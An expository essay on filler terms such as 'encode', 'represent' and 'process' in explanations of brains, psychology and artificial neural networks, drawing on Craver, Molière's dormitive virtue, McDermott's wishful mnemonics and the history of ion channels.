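# Filler Terms in Explanations of Cognition: Represent, Encode and Process

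## What a filler term is

A filler term is a word that marks an activity in a mechanism without specifying what the activity is. Such terms are common in explanations of minds and brains. Neuroscientists say that a brain area *processes* faces or that a neuron *encodes* the direction of a movement, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now write similarly about the concepts a network *represents*. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher of science Carl Craver gave a short list of such words and described when they hinder research.

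Someone who asks how a mechanical thermostat turns on the furnace may hear that it processes temperature information. That is true, but it is just as true of a digital thermostat, or of a person who watches a thermometer and works the switch by hand.

UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip*, a guide to a classroom demonstration, gives a different sort of answer. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals bonded face to face, and different metals shrink by different amounts as they cool. The change in length is ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the original length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α is the metal's coefficient of expansion, which is about 18 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and about 12 millionths for steel. If a ten-centimetre strip cooled by five degrees, the brass on its own would shorten by 9 thousandths of a millimetre and the steel by 6. The layers cannot slide past each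 other, so the strip bends toward the brass side, and its free end moves much further than either layer shrinks. When the house is cold enough, the free end touches a contact and closes a circuit that starts the furnace. As the house warms, the strip pulls away from the contact and the furnace stops.

Anyone who has this second answer can work out what would happen if the device were different. If both layers were brass, the strip would stay straight and the furnace would never start. If the strip were turned over, the furnace would come on in a warm house. The remark about processing temperature information supports neither prediction. Craver borrows from the philosopher James Woodward the idea that people who have an explanation can answer more questions about how a system would behave under changed conditions than people who have only a summary of its behaviour, and so have more control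 over it.

### Mechanisms, and the arrows between their stages

The account of the strip describes a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Philosophers have since loosened this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024) gives a minimal version, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. This version leaves out regularity so that it also covers mechanisms that run only once. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each does, and how their arrangement in space and time produces the phenomenon. In the thermostat, the parts are the two metals, the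 contact and the circuit, and their activities are shrinking, bending, touching and conducting. The organization includes the bond between the metals and the position of the contact, which has to be on the side the strip bends toward when cold.

Machamer and colleagues insisted that a list of parts and their changing states is not enough to explain a mechanism. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the activities make the sequence intelligible. Where nobody can specify the activity, the explanation has a gap, and filler terms label such arrows. In "One neuron transmits a signal to the next", the filler term is "transmits", though neurobiologists can replace it with specific activities. The first neuron releases molecules of a neurotransmitter, which diffuse across the narrow space between the cells, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change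 the voltage across its membrane. Machamer and colleagues also treat "cause" and "interact" as abstract terms that need a more specific verb, and they cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose examples of such verbs include "scrape", "push" and "burn".

One could also ask what binding consists in. Machamer and colleagues reply that explanations "bottom out" in activities that a field takes to be unproblematic. The molecular biologists of 1999, for example, did not usually go below chemical bonds to quantum mechanics. Whether a verb is a filler term therefore depends on what the people who use it could put in its place. This makes the notion relative to a field and a period, as Machamer and colleagues accept. It also means that a field can mistakenly start to treat a verb such as "encode" as a place to stop before anyone has described the activity.

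Whether a verb is filler also depends on whether it appears in the question or the answer. In its entry on mechanistic explanation, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" as a typical request for a mechanism (episodic memories are memories of particular events). "Encode" is harmless there because it names the capacity to be explained. A good answer breaks that capacity down into working parts and describes what they do. An answer that only repeated the verb would not explain the capacity.

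### When a filler term does harm

Craver calls an incomplete model of a mechanism a "mechanism sketch". It characterizes some of the mechanism's parts, activities or organization but leaves gaps. Scientists can mark a gap openly, with a black box or a question mark in a diagram, or mask it with a filler term. Craver's examples are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Suppose one engineer draws a thermostat as an arrow from "temperature" to a box with a question mark in it, and another arrow from the box to "furnace". A second engineer draws the same diagram but writes "processing" in the box. The two engineers know the same amount about how the thermostat works, but only the first diagram shows that someone still has to find out what happens inside the box.

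Craver accepts some uses of the words on his list. Later in the same paper he writes that ion channels "activate", and by then biochemists had isolated the proteins involved. He considers a filler term innocuous if researchers acknowledge it as a placeholder for work they have yet to do, or if somebody could replace it with a part, property or activity that the science already understands, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA.

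A filler term is harmful only when it hides a failure of understanding, so that "encode" amounts to "some-process-we-know-not-what", and people have forgotten that the word was provisional. They then have, in Craver's phrase, "only an illusion of understanding". Most unfinished science meets only the first condition, which is not a problem.

The second condition concerns the people who use the word, so a sentence cannot be judged by its verb alone. The same sentence can be a useful reminder in a laboratory that is working on the gap and harmful in a textbook ten years later. A better check is to ask the writer to replace the verb with a description of the activity. A writer who can do so was using the verb as an abbreviation, and one who admits that nobody knows yet was using it as a placeholder. The worrying case is a writer who offers another verb from the same list, such as "encode" for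 "represent".

Craver also reports that neuroscientists disparage people who build black-box models as "diagram makers" or "boxologists". By his own reasoning, the insult is a little misdirected, because an empty box makes a gap in an explanation easier to see than a filler term does.

### Incomplete is different from wrong

A model of a mechanism can fall short in detail, and it can fall short in truth. Craver gives each its own scale.

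Descriptions of a phenomenon range in detail from the sketch to an ideally complete description, which would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. The least detailed models reproduce a system's inputs and outputs but reveal nothing about its insides. Scientists rarely if ever reach a complete description, and Craver thinks one would be useless to human beings because they could not keep track of it. Most models lie in between, and scientists leave things out of them on purpose. Machamer and colleagues reserve "schema" for an abstract description whose omitted details somebody could supply, and "sketch" for one with gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. How much detail a good explanation needs is a separate dispute.

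The other scale runs from how a thing might work to how it does work. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were arranged as described. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that in fact produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit what is already known to varying degrees. Craver's example is that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two scales under separate headings, completeness and correctness, and prefers the phrase "how-actually-enough" because how accurate a model needs to be depends on what people are using it for.

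The thermostat shows how an explanation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. UCSB Physics describes two designs. In one, the strip itself touches the contact, and in the other it tilts a small mercury switch until the switch closes the circuit. If a technician gave a complete description of the mercury design to someone whose thermostat has a bare contact, it would only be an account of how that thermostat might work. The owner's child, who has noticed that something inside bends when it gets cold, has a correct sketch of how it does work.

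Filler terms affect how detailed a model is. Replacing one with a specific activity adds detail but may make the model less true, because the activity may be the wrong one. "Processes temperature information" is true of both designs and of any other that works. The phrase is hard to refute because it is vague, which is part of its appeal but also a reason to distrust it.

### Neuroscience's longer list

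*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, uses Craver's term to criticise how neuroscientists report their experiments. It describes a common sequence in which researchers manipulate a neural circuit and the animal's behaviour changes. This entitles them to a causal claim, for instance that activity in the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. Often they then add a sentence that looks like an explanation of the result but relies on a stock verb. A figure in the article lists nineteen common ones. Some suggest that the circuit brings the behaviour about or controls it (produces, generates, induces, determines, ensures, regulates, modulates, shapes). Others suggest that it only contributes (enables, supports, promotes, mediates, contributes to, plays a role in), and the rest leave the relation vague (involves, underlies, encodes, reveals, is associated with).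 The article argues that a sentence such as "The circuit X is involved in behavior Y" restates the correlation or the causal result. It adds that people use these verbs because they are partly aware that something is missing.

Krakauer and colleagues use Parkinson's disease as an example. Patients move slowly because they have lost dopamine in one region of the brain. A writer who added that dopamine "regulates" the vigour of movement would be repeating that finding without explaining why a shortage of dopamine makes people slow. Krakauer and colleagues point to behavioural experiments which suggested that patients have lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy differently. That is a specific proposal about what has changed, and researchers could then look for matching activity in the brains of mice.

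Only "encodes" and "produces" appear on both Craver's list and the 2017 list from Krakauer and colleagues. Craver's verbs mostly name steps inside a mechanism, whereas the 2017 verbs link a whole circuit to a whole behaviour. As a remedy, Craver wants a description of the parts and what they do. Krakauer and colleagues want a careful analysis of the behaviour first, and they doubt that a neural mechanism would be enough by itself.

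Krakauer returned to the subject in an April 2026 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 339*). He said that a scientist who finds a neuron firing in step with a movement should report only a correlation. Because that feels unsatisfying, he said, the scientist picks a verb that sounds more explanatory, but nothing supports the extra meaning. He criticised "representation" most, because he thinks people cause much confusion by using it for both psychological states and neural activity.

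His two complaints about these verbs, that they add meaning and that they add nothing, are consistent because they apply to different items on the list. "Is associated with" means only that two things are correlated, so a writer who has found a correlation can use it honestly. A reader who takes "determines" literally will conclude that the circuit fixes what the behaviour will be, which an experiment that silences the circuit cannot establish. Filler verbs that suggest a result nobody obtained are worse than those that add nothing to the data.

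### The parts of an artificial network

The same verbs are also used in descriptions of artificial neural networks, whose parts are simpler than neurons and can be inspected by anyone with access to the network. A network consists of units arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit has a number called its activation. Each connection between two units also has a number, called a weight. In a simple network, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight on that connection and adds the results. In one common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights, usually over a very large number of examples, until the network's outputs are good enough, after which the weights normally stay fixed.

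Suppose a network receives two numbers, the brightness of a left pixel and of a right pixel. Its first layer has two units. Unit A has weights 1 and 1, so it adds the two brightnesses. Unit B has weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts the right from the left. If the left pixel has brightness 2 and the right 1, then A is 3 and B is 1. If the pixels swap values, A is still 3, but B's result is −1, which the layer sets to 0. The layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is (3, 1) in the first case and (3, 0) in the second. With two units, one can plot each vector as a point on paper. Large models have thousands of units in a layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

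A direction is a fixed vector in that space, along which researchers can measure or shift an activation vector. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one. Measuring (3, 1) along it means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The same calculation gives 1.8 for (3, 0), the vector for the swapped pixels. Shifting (3, 1) by five steps in this direction adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which gives (6, 5). The measurement along the direction is then 7.6, five more than before.

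Researchers describe both units and directions as encoding concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites early work on image classifiers which suggested that single units may encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Unit B would qualify as a crude edge detector, and in its case we can see the arithmetic that "encode" refers to. For directions, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states an assumption common to much of the research, that a network's internal vector h is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept the network encodes at that moment. The equation gives "encode" a definite mathematical form but does not specify what later layers do with the sum.

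A proof in *What is Missing?* (2026) uses "encode" as both a filled and an unfilled term. It shows how a unit can encode the *absence* of a concept. The unit has negative weights from the units that encode the concept's presence, and a source of positive input keeps it active until the concept appears. For this unit, "encode" abbreviates the mechanism just described. For the units in the layer before, which encode the concept's presence, the proof takes the encoding as given. This second use is a placeholder in Craver's harmless sense, because *What is Missing?* states the assumption openly.

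Filler terms are likely to leave different gaps in explanations of brains and of artificial networks. A neuroscientist may lack the physical part, such as a protein that nobody has isolated. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and activation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the lowest level of such a network as only matrix multiplications (many weighted sums done at once) and the hardware that carries them out. There, "encode" or "process" leaves out the algorithm, the ordered steps that the arithmetic implements. Explanations of the algorithm should be "runnable", according to the same paper, meaning that someone could turn them into a program and execute it.

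## Labels that only restate what needs explaining

In a mock examination in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He replies, in comic Latin, that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. They applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes how the phrase became a byword for an explanation that fails. Such jokes were popular in Molière's time. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), an essay in French, notes that Pascal mocked the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attracting virtue" of a hook.

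The candidate commits what people now call the nominal fallacy, which is to name a thing and take the name for an explanation. His "power" is a filler term for whatever happens between swallowing opium and falling asleep. Craver complained that filler terms can hide a gap in an explanation. The candidate's critics go further, because they think he has offered no explanation at all. John Locke thought that talk of faculties, put more plainly, amounted only to saying that something able to digest does the digesting.

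### Whether the candidate added anything

The charge against him runs as follows:

1. An explanation has to add information to the statement of what it explains.
2. "Opium has a sleep-inducing power" means only that opium reliably makes people sleep.
3. So the candidate added no information, and explained nothing.

Hardly anyone denies that an explanation has to add something. As Taylor points out, even philosophers who think an explanation's merit depends on who is asking have trouble accepting one that merely repeats the question. But adding a fact is not enough. "Opium makes people sleep because it comes from poppies" adds one without helping the listener understand why opium has this effect.

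Whether an answer adds anything also depends on the question. One of Taylor's examples is the explanation that Laura fell asleep more quickly than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. Someone wondering whether Laura was ill or just bored would learn something from this. The examiners would not, because they already knew that opium makes people sleep and were asking why.

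The claim that the power is nothing more than the reliable effect is easier to dispute. Suppose a nurse gives every patient a sugar pill at eleven at night, and by midnight they are all asleep. Sleep reliably follows the pill, but the pill has no power to cause it. Opium in a locked cupboard has that power even while it is putting nobody to sleep. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Someone who attributes this disposition to opium places the cause of sleep in the opium, not in the sleepers or their surroundings, and expects it to work on new patients too.

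This is the best defence of the candidate, and it shows that a disposition claim can carry a little information. But his answer adds little to what the examiners already assumed when they asked why opium causes sleep. They knew that it does so dependably, so they could predict the next patient's sleep without hearing about a power. Hearing about one would not help them predict whether twice the dose would double the hours of sleep or kill the patient, or explain why one patient needs more than another. The answer only suggests looking for the cause in the opium rather than in the patient's surroundings.

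A defender could go further and claim that the power is a separate thing inside the opium that causes sleep. The answer is then no longer circular, but nobody knows anything about this thing except that it causes sleep. Taylor presents circularity and mystery as complementary objections, so that a defender who avoids one faces the other. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche pointed out that fire heats, dries, hardens and softens things, so philosophers who posit a faculty for each effect end up with as many faculties as effects.

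Some contemporary metaphysicians nevertheless accept explanations of this form. Alexander Bird holds that the most basic physical properties are dispositions with no further basis. He says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. Taylor reconciles the two camps by requiring that an explanation report something the phenomenon really depends on, and that the dependence be of the kind the audience is asking about. An appeal to powers might then be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar but wrong in a medical examination.

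That seems right, and we have a better answer for opium. Taylor quotes the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's explanation that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. From this we can predict that opium stripped of its alkaloids should not bring on sleep, and that a drug that blocks the receptors should stop opium from working. If there are powers at the bottom of physics, explanation may have to stop there, but it doesn't have to stop at opium's power to cause sleep.

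### Three labels from psychology

Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that many explanations in psychology are no better than the appeal to a virtue in Molière. He says researchers often sort an observation into a category, or link it to a brain area, and then treat it as explained. He wants them to describe mechanisms instead. Three of the explanations he criticizes fail to different degrees, though the comparison with Molière tends to obscure this.

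"Salience" is the closest parallel to the "sleep-inducing power" that was said to explain why opium causes sleep. Researchers have said that some sights and sounds attract more attention than others because they are more salient. If salience means the power to attract attention, this explanation only restates what needs explaining. The term is useful only if someone can measure salience without first checking what people attend to.

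Hommel also considers it circular to explain mind-reading, the ability to work out what other people think, by the right temporoparietal junction, an area toward the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This area is often active when volunteers predict the actions of someone who knows less than they do, such as a person looking for an object that was moved after they left the room. Hommel overstates his case here, because anatomists identify the area by its position. The claim that mind-reading depends on it could therefore be false, and a researcher could test it by disrupting the area with brain stimulation.

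The claim lacks any account of what the tissue does. Hommel observes that if mental activity is brain activity, some part of the brain must be active when people think about other minds. Learning which part would help if the location came with a clue to the mechanism, such as the inputs the area receives or an unusual feature of its structure. He makes the same point about mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. People can imitate what they see, so some neurons must connect seeing with doing. He grants that finding them was a great achievement, but it did not explain how the connection works.

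Hommel's third example is a delay that occurs when people do two quick tasks in close succession. In 1931 the psychologist C. W. Telford noticed that performance on speeded tasks gets worse as the time between trials shrinks. Hundreds of later studies traced the delay to a stage called response selection, which comes between perceiving the stimulus and moving. Hommel calls this research a perfect example of sorting because it assigned the effect to a stage without going on to ask why that stage is so easy to overload.

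The stage explains more than he allows, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose that perceiving a stimulus takes 100 milliseconds, selecting a response 200 and moving 100, and that people can select only one response at a time. A single task then takes 400 milliseconds. If a second stimulus arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but can't begin selecting a response to it until 300, when selection for the first task ends. The second response is complete at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after its stimulus appeared. If the second stimulus is blurred so that perceiving it takes 100 milliseconds longer, the person has perceived it by 250 and still has to wait until 300, so the second response comes no later than before. If the blurred stimulus appeared alone, the response would be delayed by the full 100 milliseconds.

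That prediction does not follow from the observation that people are slow when they do two things at once. "Response selection" therefore adds information, provided that researchers define the stage by its place in the sequence and not as "the stage that gets overloaded". Hommel's remaining question, why people cannot select two responses together, is a good one. His conjecture about the mechanism is that a person with two plans active at once has to keep track of which response belongs to which stimulus and in what order to carry them out, and that both jobs require information from almost every system involved in the tasks.

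### Words that fit every result

A label can also fail by being too broad. In "Surrogates for Theories" (1998), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complains that almost anything passes as a theory in psychology, and he describes several substitutes for real theories, including the one-word explanation. *Theories in Psychology* (2013) quotes his description of such an explanation as a broad noun, chosen to relate to the phenomenon, that "specifies no underlying mechanism or theoretical structure". He compares it to a Rorschach inkblot, in which researchers can see whatever they wish.

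His main example in *Surrogates for Theory*, a later article for the Association for Psychological Science, is "availability". Psychologists have used it to explain how people judge the frequency of events, on the theory that people think an event is common if examples of it are available to them. But the word has at different times meant the number of examples that come to mind, the ease with which they come, their vividness or their recency. When Sedlmeier and colleagues measured ease and number in 1998, the two differed, and neither correlated with the frequency judgments that availability was supposed to explain.

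"Representativeness" is a worse case because psychologists have used it to explain opposite results. After a run of reds at roulette, gamblers tend to expect black, but after a run of successful shots, basketball fans tend to expect another. Researchers attributed both expectations to representativeness. For roulette, they meant that a sequence with a black in it looks more like the output of a random wheel, while for basketball they meant that the next shot should resemble the previous ones. Each proposal is definite and might be true, but if researchers can choose between them after seeing the data, neither result can count against their explanation.

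Gigerenzer separates such words from circular restatements, in which the explanation repeats the observation in slightly different terms. His examples include Molière's opium and "inequality aversion". In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many people propose an equal split, and an economist who says only that they are averse to inequality has restated what they did. But this label is easier to defend than Gigerenzer suggests. The economist could measure how much money a person would give up in one game to avoid an unequal split, then use that amount to predict what the person does in another game, and the prediction could fail. The aversion would then be a measurable disposition, although why people have it would still need explaining.

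In *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that these substitutes persist because psychologists want a theory but would like to avoid the effort of building one and the risk of seeing it refuted. Psychologists have also studied experimentally why empty labels satisfy the people who hear them.

### Agents inside agents

An explanation can also restate the phenomenon by attributing it to something inside the person. Suppose someone asks how people recognize faces and is told that a part of the brain looks at the image from the eyes and recognizes it. This doesn't explain how that part recognizes a face. If the answer is that it contains a smaller recognizer, the same question comes up again, and so on without end. Philosophers call the imagined inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Jerry Fodor made fun of the idea in 1968 with a little man in the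 head who ties a person's shoes by following a rulebook on shoe-tying.

Daniel Dennett and others concluded that a theory may use inner agents, or homunculi, as long as it eventually gets rid of them. A theorist who gives a part some intelligence has assumed what the theory is meant to explain, and still has to explain it. Figdor sets out how to do this in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. Each part must do something different from, and simpler than, what the whole does. The theorist then keeps dividing the parts in the same way until the smallest ones need no intelligence. At that point the homunculi are, in Dennett's word, "discharged".

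An office could add 47 and 38 using two clerks, neither of whom can add numbers of more than one digit. The first looks up 7 and 8 in a table, finds 15, writes down the 5 and passes a 1 to the second. The second looks up 4 and 3, finds 7, counts up one for the 1 he received, and writes 8 in front of the 5. Together they produce 85, though neither can add 47 and 38 alone. A set of switches can do the table lookups, and nobody would say that a switch understands arithmetic. Saying only that a clerk "did the sum" would not explain how the office added the numbers.

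Figdor thinks this programme responds to a danger that does not exist. Scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts, and no regress follows. A piano string vibrates in part because its molecules vibrate. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. An explanation that mentions an activity at both levels may be incomplete, but it is not circular. She argues that rotation is unmysterious because we are familiar with it from tops and ballerinas, and because we have equations for determining whether something of any size is rotating.

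Figdor believes psychology is acquiring equations of the same kind. Her example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options, such as whether a blurry picture shows a face or a house. In the model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. In a simplified version, each glimpse adds 1 to a running total if it favours "face" and subtracts 1 if it favours "house", and the person answers "face" at +3 or "house" at −3. Moving the thresholds to +2 and −2 makes answers quicker but less accurate, because a few misleading glimpses are more likely to decide them. People show this trade-off when experimenters tell them to hurry. Researchers have also applied the model to fruit flies, but they needed experiments to find out whether it fitted. If it also fitted a group of neurons, Figdor sees no reason to deny that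 the neurons decide in the same sense as a person does.

Figdor's argument succeeds against a blanket ban on repeating a capacity, because whether neurons predict or decide should be investigated, not ruled out by definition. But the regress was a worry about explaining what a capacity consists in. Figdor cites the philosopher Elliott Sober, who distinguishes explaining why one thing rotates from explaining what rotation is. The spin of the nuclei may help explain why a particular planet rotates, but not what rotation is. People who ask how a brain recognizes a face usually want to know how anything could, and pointing to a smaller recognizer does not explain that. Figdor herself says that an explanation is incomplete until someone describes how the entities at each level realize the capacity. In the drift-diffusion model, a decision is made by adding and by stopping at a threshold. Both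 are simpler than deciding, so they are much the kind of part Dennett was asking for.

### Taking the word away

One way to test whether a label has content is to remove it and see what is left. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, recommended a version of this test to his fellow AI researchers, who often gave programs and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

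McDermott had no general objection to naming routines after their purposes, and in a longer passage, which Alex Turner quotes in *danger of suggestive terminology*, he calls the practice liberating in ordinary programming. A programmer who names a routine SORT knows what sorting is and could write the routine in several ways. No one in 1976 knew how to write UNDERSTAND, so the name described an ambition. As an alternative to G0034, McDermott suggested a name for what the routine does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. If a researcher's theory is that understanding consists in finding where paths through a network of nodes intersect, such a name makes the theory visible to colleagues, who can then doubt it. Ireson-Paine, writing about the paper 33 years later, notes that McDermott admits to the mistakes he ridicules. One of his targets was Conniver, a programming language he had helped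 to design. Its term for multiple databases was "contexts", which made it sound easy to write a program that understands sentences in context.

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that these names mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even though the usual defence is that experts know the names are shorthand. She extends McDermott's point to tests. When AI systems beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines reported that a machine had outperformed people at understanding language. That description came from the test's name, and the score alone could not establish it. Turner's list of suspect words includes "reward", which sounds like something a system wants, although in training it is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system. Researchers who name the features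 they find inside language models face the same temptation to use flattering names. McDermott's rule allows that such a name may be accurate. G0034 may turn out to implement understanding, but its programmer has to show that it does.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, based a similar rule on the party game Taboo, in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. His *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* recommends that people in an argument describe a thing as if seeing it for the first time, without using its usual name. A bat, for example, becomes a long, tapering wooden rod that a person can grip at the narrow end and swing. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* adds that the ban also covers every synonym.

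Yudkowsky's rule reveals when a speaker has nothing to put in place of the word. A speaker who passes that test by describing a routine exactly can still fail McDermott's if they have not shown that the routine deserves its name. The programmer who wrote NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER could describe every step of it without the word "understand", and might still be wrong to think that the program understood anything.

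Suppose someone says, "People notice the man in the red shirt because he is salient." McDermott's rule changes this to "People notice him because he is high in G0034", and the listener will want to know how to measure G0034. Yudkowsky's rule requires the speaker to try again without "salient" or a synonym such as "eye-catching". "People tend to look at him" is allowed, but it only repeats the observation. A speaker who can do no better was, like Molière's candidate, only restating what needed explaining.

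A better answer to why people notice him would be "His shirt is much redder than the clothes around him." If redness is scored from 0 to 10, his shirt might score 9 while the clothes of the people near him average 2, a difference of 7. If he walks into a crowd of football supporters whose shirts average 9, the difference falls to 0 and people should stop noticing him. They should instead notice a man in a grey shirt that scores 1, a difference of 8. The answer may be wrong. Perhaps people were looking because the man in red was waving, which someone could check by asking him to keep still.

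This answer describes what in the scene draws people's eyes, but not how a brain compares one shirt with its neighbours, so "compares" is the next word to replace. In an artificial network, part of the replacement could be a unit like the one in the two-pixel example, which subtracts one brightness from another. For a brain, someone would have to find the neurons that make the comparison and work out how they do it.

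## Placeholders that were later filled in

Biologists have several times worked out what activity a filler term stood for. In the 1960s, "channel" meant only that ions (charged atoms) somehow got through the membrane of a cell, and some senior biophysicists wanted to keep to that meaning until they had better evidence. Today the word means a protein with a pore that lets ions through the membrane.

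### An equation without channels

A nerve cell signals with an action potential, a rapid swing in the voltage across its membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an action potential, sodium ions rush in and drive the voltage up to about +35 millivolts, and then potassium ions flow out and bring it back down. Two Cambridge physiologists measured these currents in an unusually thick nerve fibre from the squid, using a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, then described the total current with one equation:

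I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

I is the current through a square centimetre of membrane, and V is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions such as chloride. Each multiplies a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, by the difference between V and the voltage at which those ions have no net flow. The constants gK and gNa are the maximum potassium and sodium conductances, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of them available at a given moment. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time.

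Hodgkin and Huxley proposed a possible physical interpretation of m³h, in which sodium can cross the membrane at a site only when three "activating" molecules have all moved to the inner side and no "inactivating" molecule is blocking the way. Then m is the fraction of activating molecules on the inner side, and h is the fraction of inactivating molecules that are not blocking. If the molecules move independently, m³h is the fraction of sites that are open. In the resting fibre, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so fewer than one site in ten thousand is open. If the voltage jumps and m rises to 0.9 before h has changed, the fraction becomes 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 44 per cent. When h then falls to 0.1, only about 7 per cent of sites are open, so the sodium current is brief even if the voltage stays high.

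The equations predicted the shape, size and speed of the action potential well, but Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that this success was "no evidence in favour of" the molecular mechanism they had in mind. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium data better than n⁴, but they thought the improvement was not worth the extra complication, so the 4 was not a count of anything. For sodium, they could have used one variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose two variables because two were easier to work with.

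Hodgkin and Huxley did rule out their initial idea, that a negatively charged molecule carries sodium ions across the membrane. If it did, a change in voltage would first move these carriers inward, and negative charge moving inward is equivalent to an outward current. A large outward current should therefore have come before the inward rush of sodium, but they recorded none. As they pointed out, this ruled out their version of the carrier theory but not every version.

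Hodgkin and Huxley could also describe some properties of the missing mechanism. A change of only 4 millivolts in membrane potential multiplied the sodium conductance by about 2.7. A particle with a single charge would need a change of about 25 millivolts to have that effect, so whatever controlled the conductance had to behave as if it carried about six charges. Its movement should produce a small current of its own. They had seen no sign of this current and concluded that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current.

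### What people were allowed to mean by "channel"

The word "channel" does not appear in the 1952 papers. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong, who began their research in the following decade, used it to mean a water-filled pore in a protein. They proposed that ions pass through these pores, that sodium and potassium have separate pores with gates that open and close, and that certain drugs work by plugging the pores.

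Craver quotes Hille's recollection that, at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who wanted to say "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes a 1966 session at which Armstrong and Hille both had "channel" in their titles. The chair, Toshio Narahashi, began by banning the word. When they objected, he let them use it "provided it did not imply any mechanism!"

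The sceptics' doubts were reasonable. Many biophysicists still favoured carriers, and the physiologist Ichiji Tasaki thought that large membrane molecules switching between two stable states could explain nerve signals without any channels. Speakers who disavowed a mechanism were being honest about what was unknown, but "channel" would have remained a placeholder if everybody had stopped there. Hille and Armstrong made progress by making claims about channels that experiments could contradict.

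Some of the early evidence that sodium and potassium took separate routes came from poisons and drugs. Tetrodotoxin, a poison found in certain fish, stopped the sodium current and left the potassium current alone, while a compound called TEA did the reverse. Hille then tested which other ions could use the sodium route and estimated that its narrowest part measured about 3 by 5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Some small ions that contained a methyl group could not pass, while larger ones without it could, so size alone did not explain the results and the ions seemed to interact with the wall of the pore.

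Armstrong put a relative of TEA with a long oily tail inside the squid fibre. The potassium current started normally and then died away, as it would if the molecule could plug the pore only after a gate opened. Extra potassium outside the fibre cleared the block faster, which was hard to explain with a carrier but made sense if the ions were entering a tube from the outer end and knocking the molecule out.

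In 1973 Armstrong and his colleague Francisco Bezanilla recorded the small current that Hodgkin and Huxley had predicted, showing that something charged in the membrane moves before the sodium flows. They replaced the sodium with ions that could not cross, added tetrodotoxin, and cancelled out the ordinary charging of the membrane by pairing each voltage step with an opposite one. The remaining current was about 2 per cent of the peak sodium current, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023).

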